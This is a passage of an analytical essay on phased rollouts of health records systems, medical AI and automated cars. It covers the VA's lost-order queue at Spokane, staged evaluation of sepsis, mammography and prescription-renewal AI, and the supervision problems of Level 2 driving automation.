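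That is moderately good news about having electronic records, but it reveals little about the danger in the first weeks after a hospital installs them. Many of the studies compared patients with and without such records, often years later, and some tested only one function. One of the two studies that reported an increase was a trial of an alert for kidney injury, not of a whole new records system.

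The other, by Yong Han and colleagues (2005), is the best-known warning in this field. They studied children transferred from other hospitals to a children's hospital in Pittsburgh for specialised care. The hospital had introduced electronic ordering throughout the building over six days. In the 13 months before, 39 of 1,394 transferred children died (2.8%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). Before the change, staff could order drugs while a child was on the way, but the new system accepted no orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Doctors and nurses also spent more time at computers and less at the bedside.

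Michael Barnett and colleagues (2016) found nothing similar in a much larger study of 17 US hospitals that had switched to new record systems. They compared outcomes for older patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, in the 90 days before and after the switch, and used 399 other hospitals in the same areas as controls. The switch was not significantly associated with deaths within 30 days, readmissions or a standard set of safety events.

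Both results could be correct. Minutes matter for a critically ill child arriving by ambulance, whereas most older inpatients can wait a little longer for a drug. The Pittsburgh study also covered only one hospital and had no control group, so something else that changed that year may explain part of the rise. Barnett and colleagues averaged over 17 hospitals, which could hide the effect of one badly managed switch. They also could not have detected a small effect. With about 26,000 admissions after the switch and a death rate near 7%, three extra deaths per thousand, or about 80 in all, could have looked like chance variation.

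How a hospital installs a system also seems to matter. Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) found no increase in deaths in the intensive care unit of a Seattle children's hospital after it adopted the same commercial product. So the product alone probably doesn't explain what happened in Pittsburgh.

Deaths are therefore a poor criterion for deciding whether a phased rollout should move to its next step. A single hospital would notice if deaths doubled among its sickest patients, but it would hardly notice a smaller increase. It needs earlier signs of trouble, and lost orders are among the most useful.

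### Veterans Affairs: the queue nobody could see

VA cares for more than 9 million veterans and had used its own record system, VistA, for over 30 years. After three failed attempts to modernise it, the department chose Cerner's system in 2017, partly because the US military was installing the same one. It planned to install the system in its hospitals in phases over a decade. The first hospital to switch was the Mann-Grandstaff medical centre in Spokane, Washington, on 24 October 2020.

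*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), by the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, gives the fullest account of what followed. To order a scan or an appointment, a doctor had to pick from a drop-down list of every location in the hospital, including many that Cerner had not linked to that kind of order. If the doctor picked one of those, the system let the doctor sign the order and showed that it had gone through. It then put the order in a holding area called the "unknown queue", where the clinic that should have acted on it could not see it, instead of returning it to the doctor.

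Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported missing orders, because patients had been asking about scans that nobody had booked. The next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 missing orders. These came from the changeover, when staff had to copy radiology orders by hand from the old system into the new one. By June 2021 the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, including 8,531 for radiology.

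After the queue was found, a Cerner employee had to send the hospital a daily list of the orders in it, and staff had to cancel and re-enter each one. Cerner removed the unlinked locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022, 16 months after the first report.

VA's clinical reviewers made 1,286 assessments and found 149 harm events, of which two were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a doctor had ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The order went to the queue and nobody booked the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and a plan to kill himself, and was hospitalized. "Minor" meant no injury and no extra care, but it included a patient with uncontrolled diabetes who waited 14 months for an appointment.

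VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of this. He argued that the radiology orders did not belong in the count, blamed most unfilled orders on human error, and asked for a comparison with orders that went unfilled in the old system. Any gate should compare the new system with the one it replaces, and the inspectors had already asked an expert on VistA, who confirmed that it warned the doctor about an invalid order and did not let the doctor sign it. The human-error argument is also weak, because the software offered doctors the wrong choices and then indicated that those choices were correct.

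VA could have learned about the problem from Cerner's earlier customers instead of from patients in Spokane. Those customers were in effect earlier stages of the same release, but VA never received their findings. Every Cerner customer had the option of an unknown queue, and some had been discussing their difficulties with it on the company's help forum since 2014. VA OIG found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue before the switch. Cerner later produced documents stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that person told the inspectors they had not known it existed.

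### From one hospital to five

VA had several chances to stop before the second hospital. In February 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, advised it to postpone further sites until it had dealt with all serious test findings. VA agreed, according to Harris (2025), a GAO director, in her testimony *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. VA also paused in 2021 to review the whole programme. It then went live in Walla Walla, Washington, in March 2022, in Columbus, Ohio, in April, and at two Oregon hospitals in June.

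GAO later reported no serious test findings at the sites after Spokane, so VA had reason to proceed on that criterion. But the criterion did not cover live use, where the queue was a problem. In May 2022 a VA health official told the company that its fixes were inadequate. On 23 June the programme's executive director told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they had checked that morning and found 522.

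Information about harm also did not affect the decision. Staff had told senior leaders in late 2021 that the queue was hurting patients. In April 2022, the month of the Columbus switch, the executive director testified to Congress that he did not believe there was any evidence the system had harmed a patient.

Phasing still protected many people. For 17 months, only one VA hospital, in Spokane, used the new system. If all 170 had switched on the same day and each had lost as many orders as Spokane did, VA would have lost nearly 1.9 million orders by the following June, and about 25,000 harm events might have followed. Hospitals vary in size, so the actual numbers could have been very different, but surely far larger than Spokane's. VA could also send a safety team to Spokane, which it could hardly have done for all 170 hospitals.

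Staging did much less to reveal the fault. A technician found it because patients asked about missing appointments, and VA learned how much harm the fault had done only by having clinicians review individual cases. Patients who never knew that a doctor had ordered a follow-up would not have known to ask. The small first stage gave VA time to investigate, but people had to choose to use that time and then to hold back the next hospitals. Intermountain postponed a region when earlier ones had problems, but VA added four hospitals while its own staff were still reporting that the fixes did not work.

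In late 2022 Oracle, which had bought Cerner that June, said it had completed a fix for the routing problem, Stars and Stripes (2022) reported. Dawn Gertson, a Spokane doctor who had used half a dozen record systems in 35 years, told the newspaper that the hospital's difficulties went beyond the usual effort of learning new software. Managers can easily mistake such difficulties for ordinary adjustment, as TSB did when it treated early faults as teething problems.

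VA stopped switching more hospitals to the new system in April 2023, except for one near Chicago that it shares with the military, which switched in March 2024. The first five hospitals kept using the new system rather than returning to VistA while VA repaired it, and by June 2024 VA had made more than 1,500 changes to its configuration, according to GAO (2025). Legis1 reports that 58 of 71 users GAO interviewed in 2023 and 2024 thought the system had increased the risk to patients. GAO selected those users, so they may not be typical, but in VA's own survey of September 2024 only 13% of respondents agreed that the system made them as efficient as possible. Michael Baumgartner, who represents eastern Washington in Congress, said his region's hospitals had been "essentially the guinea pigs", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Oracle layoffs raise new concerns for VA’s electronic medical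 records rollout*.

### The restart in 2026

Before VA resumed the rollout, Seema Verma, an executive at its supplier, Oracle, told Congress that the system's consistent performance in 2025 showed it could support deployments at scale (Verma, 2025). VA reported an incident-free rate of 96.7% over 18 months, against a target of 95%, and said that staff satisfaction had doubled since 2024 (*Senators raise concerns over VA Oracle Health EHR rollout*, Becker's Hospital Review).

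These figures are encouraging about crashes and interruptions, but they are weaker evidence about silent faults, because an incident is counted only if someone notices it. The Spokesman-Review, Spokane's newspaper, found that VA had warned staff in August 2025 that the system was failing to record information about upcoming appointments. The problem had lasted two days by then, so someone noticed it much sooner than Cerner fixed the queue.

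The next stage was larger than any before it. Four Michigan hospitals went live together on 11 April 2026 (Audacy, *Federal Electronic Health Record live at four VA hospitals in Michigan*, 2026), although lawmakers had worried about simultaneous switches (Government Executive, 2025). Hospitals in Ohio, Kentucky and Indiana followed, then Anchorage and Cleveland in the autumn, bringing the total to 13 for the year and 19 overall. A June announcement carried by the American Legion (2026) described feedback from Michigan as "exceptionally positive". *Beyond Go-Live* (2026), from the veterans' organisation VFW, praised the year's progress but asked for continued oversight.

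Harris (2026), in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, reported that VA had still not fully carried out 14 of GAO's 18 recommendations. VA had made progress by completing the two from 2021 about serious test findings. The unfinished ones included ten from 2023, one of which was for an independent assessment of how well the system works for staff in hospitals already using it. Assessors could look for lost orders without waiting for a patient to ask about them.

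In November 2026, the association of VA's physicians and dentists urged a pause for independent patient safety reviews, and for repairs at the hospitals already using the system, before any more hospitals switched, according to Graham (2026), in *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*. The same month, a former Oracle employee alleged that the company had laid her off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*.

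The VA's leaders have answered their critics mostly in general terms. *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026) quotes the VA secretary, Doug Collins, as saying that the Anchorage and Cleveland switches "had no problems at all". His deputy, Paul Lawrence, called people with concerns about Cleveland "very present-level luddites". Collins complained that people had told him to fix the programme and were telling him to slow down now that he was fixing it. He also ruled out going back to the old system, saying "This is what we use now."

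Collins made his claim about Anchorage and Cleveland within weeks of the switch, which is too early to rule out the kind of harm seen at Spokane. Staff there knew about lost orders within a week, but VA did not begin its clinical review of the harm until eight months later.

His stronger point was that about 90% of the product is now the same at every VA hospital, and that this standardisation has helped the rollout. It should also make each stage more informative about the next, because a fault that appears in Detroit will probably exist in Cleveland too.

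VA plans to switch 26 more hospitals in 2027, an average of one every two weeks, and the rest by 2031. If a new fault took as long to assess as the one in Spokane, about 17 more hospitals would switch before the review of harm began.

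## How is medical AI introduced in stages, and what does each stage show?

Medical AI makes some judgements itself, such as whether a shadow on a scan looks like cancer, whereas a record system mostly passes on decisions that doctors have already made. Developers of medical AI therefore have to show that its judgements are right, and also that they reach the right person. A careful developer would collect that evidence in five steps: test the system on past records, run it silently on current patients, let it advise clinicians, compare it with ordinary care in a trial, and only then let it act alone while doctors check samples of its work. Few products have gone through all five steps in that order.

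### Past records and simulated patients

A test on past records is quick and puts no patient at risk. Developers take, say, 10,000 old scans from patients whose final diagnosis they know, and count how often the program's diagnosis matches. They can include more cases of a rare disease than one hospital sees in a decade. If the program does badly, it needs no further testing.

Doing well on old records is weaker evidence, because they include late results and corrections that live records don't yet have. Old records also reflect what doctors already suspected, so a program that seems to predict an infection may only be picking up that a doctor ordered a test for it.

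Simulated cases are harder because the AI has to decide what to find out. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in Science that October, that tested the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians. Both asked questions and ordered tests before naming a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

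King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that an earlier version of the AI solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians, but those physicians could not look anything up. The later comparison is fairer because physicians could use reference materials, and the AI still has a large lead.

But simulated patients, unlike some real ones, don't forget which tablets they take or go home before a blood test. Each of the journal's cases also has a diagnosis to find, whereas many people who see a doctor about a cough have nothing seriously wrong with them. The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO can reason well from the facts it is given, but we don't yet know how it would do with a confused patient and a missing test result.

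### Silent running and the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic makes the record software that many American hospitals use, and it offered those hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had the model before Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) published a large independent test of it.

"External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients" compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the threshold tested, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not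 treated promptly, the group for whom it was most needed.

A hospital could have found this out by running the model silently for a few months and counting the hits and false alarms. It would also have learned whether its own data reached the model correctly and on time, which it can't learn from a test on another hospital's records.

A subtler problem with silent running is that doctors keep treating the patients. If a doctor treats an infection early, the sepsis that the model predicted may never develop, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm. Silent running can also make a model look better than it is. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) re-examined Epic's model and found that many of its apparent successes had come too late to help patients. When they left out the scores it gave after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, it did no better than chance.

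Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, as Casey Ross reported for STAT. From January 2025, federal rules required sellers of certified record software to give hospitals information on how such models were developed and tested. In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping that requirement. Even with full disclosure, a hospital would still have to check the model on its own patients.

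### Advice to a clinician

Once the output appears on a screen, developers can find out whether anyone uses it. In February 2024, Penda Health, a company that runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, a language model that comments on a clinician's notes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians used the first version, which gave feedback only on request, in about 60% of visits. Because clinicians are unlikely to ask for help with a mistake they haven't noticed, the second version, in January 2025, checked visits in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for the most serious concerns.

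Penda then gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and compared the two groups over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Much of this improvement depended on how Penda introduced the tool. Clinicians ignored many of the red signals at first, and acted on more of them after Penda coached them and tracked their responses.

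The effect on patients' recovery is less clear. When Penda contacted them afterwards, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers also saw only the notes, so if AI Consult led clinicians to write fuller ones, some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Penda also carried out the study with OpenAI, whose model it was using. I still think the study is strong evidence for this stage, because most medical AI has never been tested in a randomised comparison in ordinary clinics.

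### A randomised trial

A much larger trial, in breast screening in Sweden, followed patients for long enough to see what the AI had missed. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or one supported by AI. In the AI group, the system scored the risk in each image. One radiologist then read most of the images and two read those with the highest scores, with the AI's marks to guide them.

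Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in The Lancet. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with AI.

Finding more cancers at screening is not always good for patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also count the cancers that women discover between screenings. These tend to be more dangerous, so a fall in their number would suggest that the AI was finding tumours that would have caused harm. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a 12% lower rate. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from about a third fewer of these cancers to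 nearly a fifth more.

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than reading without AI, and it did. Recruitment ended in December 2022, but the researchers then had to wait two years for cancers to appear between screenings. A developer who released a new version every six months would have replaced the tested one several times by then. The result also applies only to screening in which at least one radiologist reads every image.

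### When the rollout is the experiment

A health service that wants AI in all its clinics may be unwilling to leave half of them without it for years. It can use a stepped-wedge trial instead, in which every clinic eventually gets the system but chance decides the order. With eight clinics and five months, the schedule might be:

| Clinics | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
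| A and B | Usual care | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| C and D | Usual care | Usual care | AI | AI | AI |
| E and F | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | AI | AI |
| G and H | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | AI |

Comparing each clinic with itself before and after the switch removes lasting differences between clinics, such as older patients at one of them. Comparing clinics within the same month removes the effect of the season, much as the comparison with unswitched sites did in the Intermountain study. Both comparisons are necessary because most of the months in which clinics use the AI come late in the rollout.

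Random order matters because managers who choose the order themselves tend to start with their best-prepared clinics, which might have improved anyway. Intermountain's rollout followed a pattern similar to the one in the table, but it was not a randomised trial.

Gabriel Escobar and colleagues (2020) used a staggered rollout to measure a program's effect without the full trial design. The program predicts which hospital patients are about to deteriorate, and Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, introduced it at 19 hospitals one after another. At hospitals still waiting for it, the researchers worked out which patients would have triggered an alert, and compared them with patients who triggered one at hospitals already using it. Deaths within 30 days were about 16% lower where the program was running. Specially trained nurses at a remote centre screened the alerts before calling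 the ward, so the benefit came from the program and the nurses together.

A stepped-wedge trial works best if clinics switch on schedule, which conflicts with using each step as a gate that can stop the rollout. If clinics A and B report injuries in February, C and D should not start in March just to keep the trial on schedule. The organisers can deal with this by writing down beforehand what would halt the rollout and leaving enough time between steps to measure any harm.

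### How good a fallback is the clinician?

In most of these stages, a clinician reads the AI's output and can overrule it. This protects patients only if the clinician notices the errors, and experiments suggest that even good doctors miss many of them.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

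Training does not seem to solve this. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnosis, while the others scored 85%. With real patients, doctors might take more care, or might be more rushed.

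If supervisors' attention fades as errors become rare, as Chu warned, a better AI may leave patients no safer. Suppose an AI makes an error in 5 cases out of 100 and the doctor catches 80% of the errors, so one reaches a patient. The developers then cut the errors to 2 in 100, but the doctor becomes less attentive and catches only half. One error in 100 cases still reaches a patient, although a team that measured only the AI would report a large improvement.

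Doctors may also lose skills they no longer practise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed at the centres too, but if using AI caused the drop, rollback is a weaker safeguard, because switching the AI off would leave patients with doctors who are worse at the task than they were before it was introduced.

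Asking clinicians to record their own opinion before they see the AI's would help, but it would use up much of the time the AI saves. A hospital could also insert known errors into the AI's output and measure how many its staff catch, as airports do with fake images of weapons on baggage scanners.

### Utah: renewing prescriptions without a doctor

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system run by the company Doctronic. The patient shows an old label or pill bottle and answers questions about side effects and other medicines. The system checks pharmacy records and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The state has waived some of its licensing rules for the trial.

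#### How many cases do doctors check?

Published accounts disagree about this. The signed contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets three stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
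3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the first limit as 250 patients. But Medical Economics (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reported it as 250 decisions in each class of drug. The list of permitted drugs has at least nine classes, so the per-class figure would require at least 2,250 reviews before the AI worked alone in all of them. The contract allows the state to amend the plan in writing, which might explain the difference.

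The stricter version would be much more informative, because 250 patients spread across the roughly 190 drugs on the list is little more than one per drug. That is probably also too few to reveal rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in 1 renewal in 1,000, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250.

Doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic refill in July, although the company expected to move to full automation soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

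#### A count without a pass mark

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required results. Completing the first stage therefore depends more on handling enough requests than on how well the AI performs. Utah did better with a second pilot, run by Legion. The Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98% on Legion's first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000.

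Doctronic would have missed that mark. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The company's 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second doctor thought so, which can raise the number but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the contract doesn't require them to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation.

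Doctors thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and one of the founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would be convenient for patients, but a wrong renewal can injure someone, while a needless referral takes a little of their time, so the two kinds of disagreement shouldn't count equally. A retuned system would also differ from the one the doctors had reviewed, at least in borderline cases, where mistakes are most likely.

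#### What neither the AI nor the reviewer can see

The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so the agreement rate couldn't reveal errors that both made because information was missing. For example, if a patient's kidneys had begun to fail and the patient didn't mention it, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges the gap, explaining that the pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, while a full health record may show recent blood tests, a new diagnosis or a pregnancy. It concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, Doctronic's area of work. It nevertheless recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or accept a free video visit.

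Its main argument is that ordinary renewals aren't done very carefully either. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based only on the dispensing history. A strict rule could also shut out people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, and some of them might stop taking their medicine. These points are reasonable, and Doctronic should be compared with the care its patients would otherwise get, including those who would get none.

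The memo is less convincing on the choice of drugs. It argues that full records matter less because the list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it asks for current laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners on that list. It also recommends removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that had passed the earlier expert review.

The Utah Medical Board (2026), which licenses the state's doctors, objected that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a doctor was reviewing every refill in the first stage, but this answers the objection only for that stage.

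#### Results so far

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit. The contract requires Doctronic to report only the harm it learns about. A patient who reacts badly to a renewed drug may go to an emergency department where the staff don't know about the pilot, so the lack of reports is only mildly reassuring.

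According to Nonalgorithmic, figures later obtained by journalists show that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and each time two doctors disagreed with the AI. That is about 1 in 180 if they reviewed all 2,317 requests, and more if they reviewed fewer. It is hard to know how bad this is without having the same reviewers check a batch of renewals by human doctors, which would be an inexpensive and useful addition to the pilot.

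Utah, meanwhile, announced new pilots in October for acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, along with outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). The acne system can issue a first prescription, a larger step than renewing one, but KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case.

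### Changing the software after approval

Developers keep improving medical AI after its release, and each change could make earlier test results out of date. In the United States, the maker of an approved medical device normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule works better for a device that rarely changes, such as a hip implant, than for software that developers retrain every few months.

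A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for changes in advance. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The methods must specify which data the maker will use for retraining and testing, what score the new version must reach, and how users will get the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release any version that meets it without another application, but can't release a version that fails its tests.

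The maker of a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans for a radiologist could plan to retrain it on more scans to improve its accuracy, or to extend it to another brand of scanner. The plan has to keep the device within its intended use. Marking tumours in the liver would be a new use and need a new review, as would issuing reports that no radiologist reads, even if the code stayed the same. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance specifies when a modification still requires a new submission.

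The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes that version as largely consistent with the earlier draft. The FDA issued the current final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The guidance consists of recommendations, but a 2022 law gives the FDA the power to approve the plans.

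Such a plan fully qualifies as a gate because the maker commits to the pass mark before seeing the results, and an outside body has to accept it. But the tests may use only stored data, so an update could go straight from those tests to every hospital at once, without silent running or a small first group. A maker can avoid this by writing both steps into the plan.

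## Should an automated car gain features or gain territory?

A clinician often has minutes or hours to notice a mistake made by medical AI, while a driver may have two seconds to notice one made by an automated car. A company that automates cars therefore has to decide early whether to rely on a driver to catch mistakes.

Companies have taken two routes. On the feature route, a carmaker sells cars to the public and adds driving features through software updates, while the owner supervises the driving. Tesla is the best-known example. On the territory route, a company builds a system that does all the driving, runs it in one small area, and then extends it to more places, higher speeds and worse weather. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, took this route.

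*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a road-safety institute that American insurers fund, describes the three of the six levels of driving automation needed to distinguish the two routes. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the driver can stop supervising in specified conditions but must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car does all the driving in specified conditions and needs no supervision. The feature route starts at Level 2, and its supporters hope to improve the system until the driver has nothing left to do. The territory route starts at Level 4 and stays there while the specified conditions widen.

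The two routes also have different fallbacks when the automation fails. A Level 2 car depends on its owner to take over, while a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop, sometimes with advice from staff in a remote centre.

### The case for adding features

Adding features produces far more data than adding territory. *Design Criteria to Architect Continuous Experimentation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Giaimo and Berger, 2017) describes how Tesla used updates to turn driver assistance step by step into supervised self-driving. By the end of 2015, Tesla had sold more than 100,000 cars, and they had covered around 2 billion miles. Waymo did not reach 271 million miles without a driver until June 2026. The larger fleet encounters rare events, such as a sofa falling off a lorry, more often. The carmaker can also run unfinished software in the background in customers' cars and compare what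 the software planned with what the owners did.

But people drove most of those 2 billion miles themselves, and even the automated miles reflect how the car and driver perform together. If the driver brakes first, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped in time. A supervised fleet can therefore reveal many faults, but it gives weak evidence about how the system would perform alone, which the company needs to know before it removes human supervision.

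Features also help people sooner. Jessica Cicchino (2017) found that cars with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as similar cars without them. Drivers could buy this protection years before most could hail a driverless taxi. Familiarity is a benefit too, as Fred Wilson argued, provided the system deserves the trust people come to place in it.

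However, the success of emergency braking is not evidence that automated steering will also succeed, because the person's role is different. Emergency braking steps in if the human driver fails, whereas a Level 2 system does much of the driving and the person has to step in if it fails.

Engineers have also adapted canary releases to cars. *Staged rollouts become safety evidence* (Sanghi, 2026) recommends them for driver-assistance updates, with gates based on measurements such as how long the software takes to process each cycle and how often it restarts. These gates wouldn't detect that drivers had stopped paying attention, because the measurements describe only the car. A canary stage of a few days would also end before most drivers had time to become careless.

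### Why better automation can mean a worse supervisor

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a warning similar to Chu's about supervisors' fading attention in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skills they don't practise, and they need those skills just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Airlines regularly send pilots back to the simulator, but someone who buys a car with Level 2 automation may get no training.

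Google met the same problem in 2013, as Chris Urmson, who then led its self-driving car project, described in a 2015 TED talk. The company lent cars that could drive themselves on freeways to about 100 employees from outside the project, gave them two hours of training and told them to pay attention. The employees loved the cars, but video from inside one showed a man at 65 mph turning round to search his bag for a laptop and a cable to charge his phone. Google gave up on supervised driving and worked on cars that would need no driver. Urmson argued that driver assistance would not gradually turn into self-driving, however hard engineers worked on it.

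A rough calculation shows why the middle of the feature route is the dangerous part. If an owner drives 12,000 miles a year and the system needs rescuing every 100 miles, the owner steps in about twice a week and learns to be wary. If engineers make the system a hundred times better, the owner steps in about once a year, and the car seems almost perfect. But according to the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers in its cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. If every missed rescue led to an injury, the owner of the improved car would have to catch about 25 of every 26 failures to match an ordinary driver, while getting only about one real emergency a year to practice on.

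Experiments support parts of this argument. Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent 20 volunteers cars with driver assistance for a month. Drivers whose car also kept itself in its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph, signalling them to take over when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and a car at that speed covers half a mile in the longer time.

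Carmakers have responded with cameras that check where the driver is looking. These probably help, but they cannot confirm that drivers who see a hazard realise they will have to deal with it. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not react. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it.

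None of these experiments shows how many injuries supervised automation causes on real roads. Tesla's own figures don't show whether it prevents crashes or causes them either. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot software in use, against a US average of about one every 700,000 miles. But owners use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Tesla also counts mainly crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or similar device, while the national figure includes milder ones. Both differences make Autopilot look safer in the comparison.

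The territory route also depends on drivers to supervise the car during testing. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The test driver had been watching a television show on a phone. Uber had recently reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A company can train and monitor paid test drivers more easily than it can a million customers, but Uber had not done this well.

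### What regulators found at Tesla

Tesla has sold two main packages. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, and Full Self-Driving also handles turns, traffic lights and city streets. Both are Level 2 systems when owners use them.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and identified 467 relevant to its concerns. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. It concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system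 that let drivers do so little.

In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal commitment to fix a safety defect, and the fix may be only a software update. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the country, to add stronger warnings and to suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Some cars crashed after receiving the update, so NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the fix was adequate. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily undo that part.

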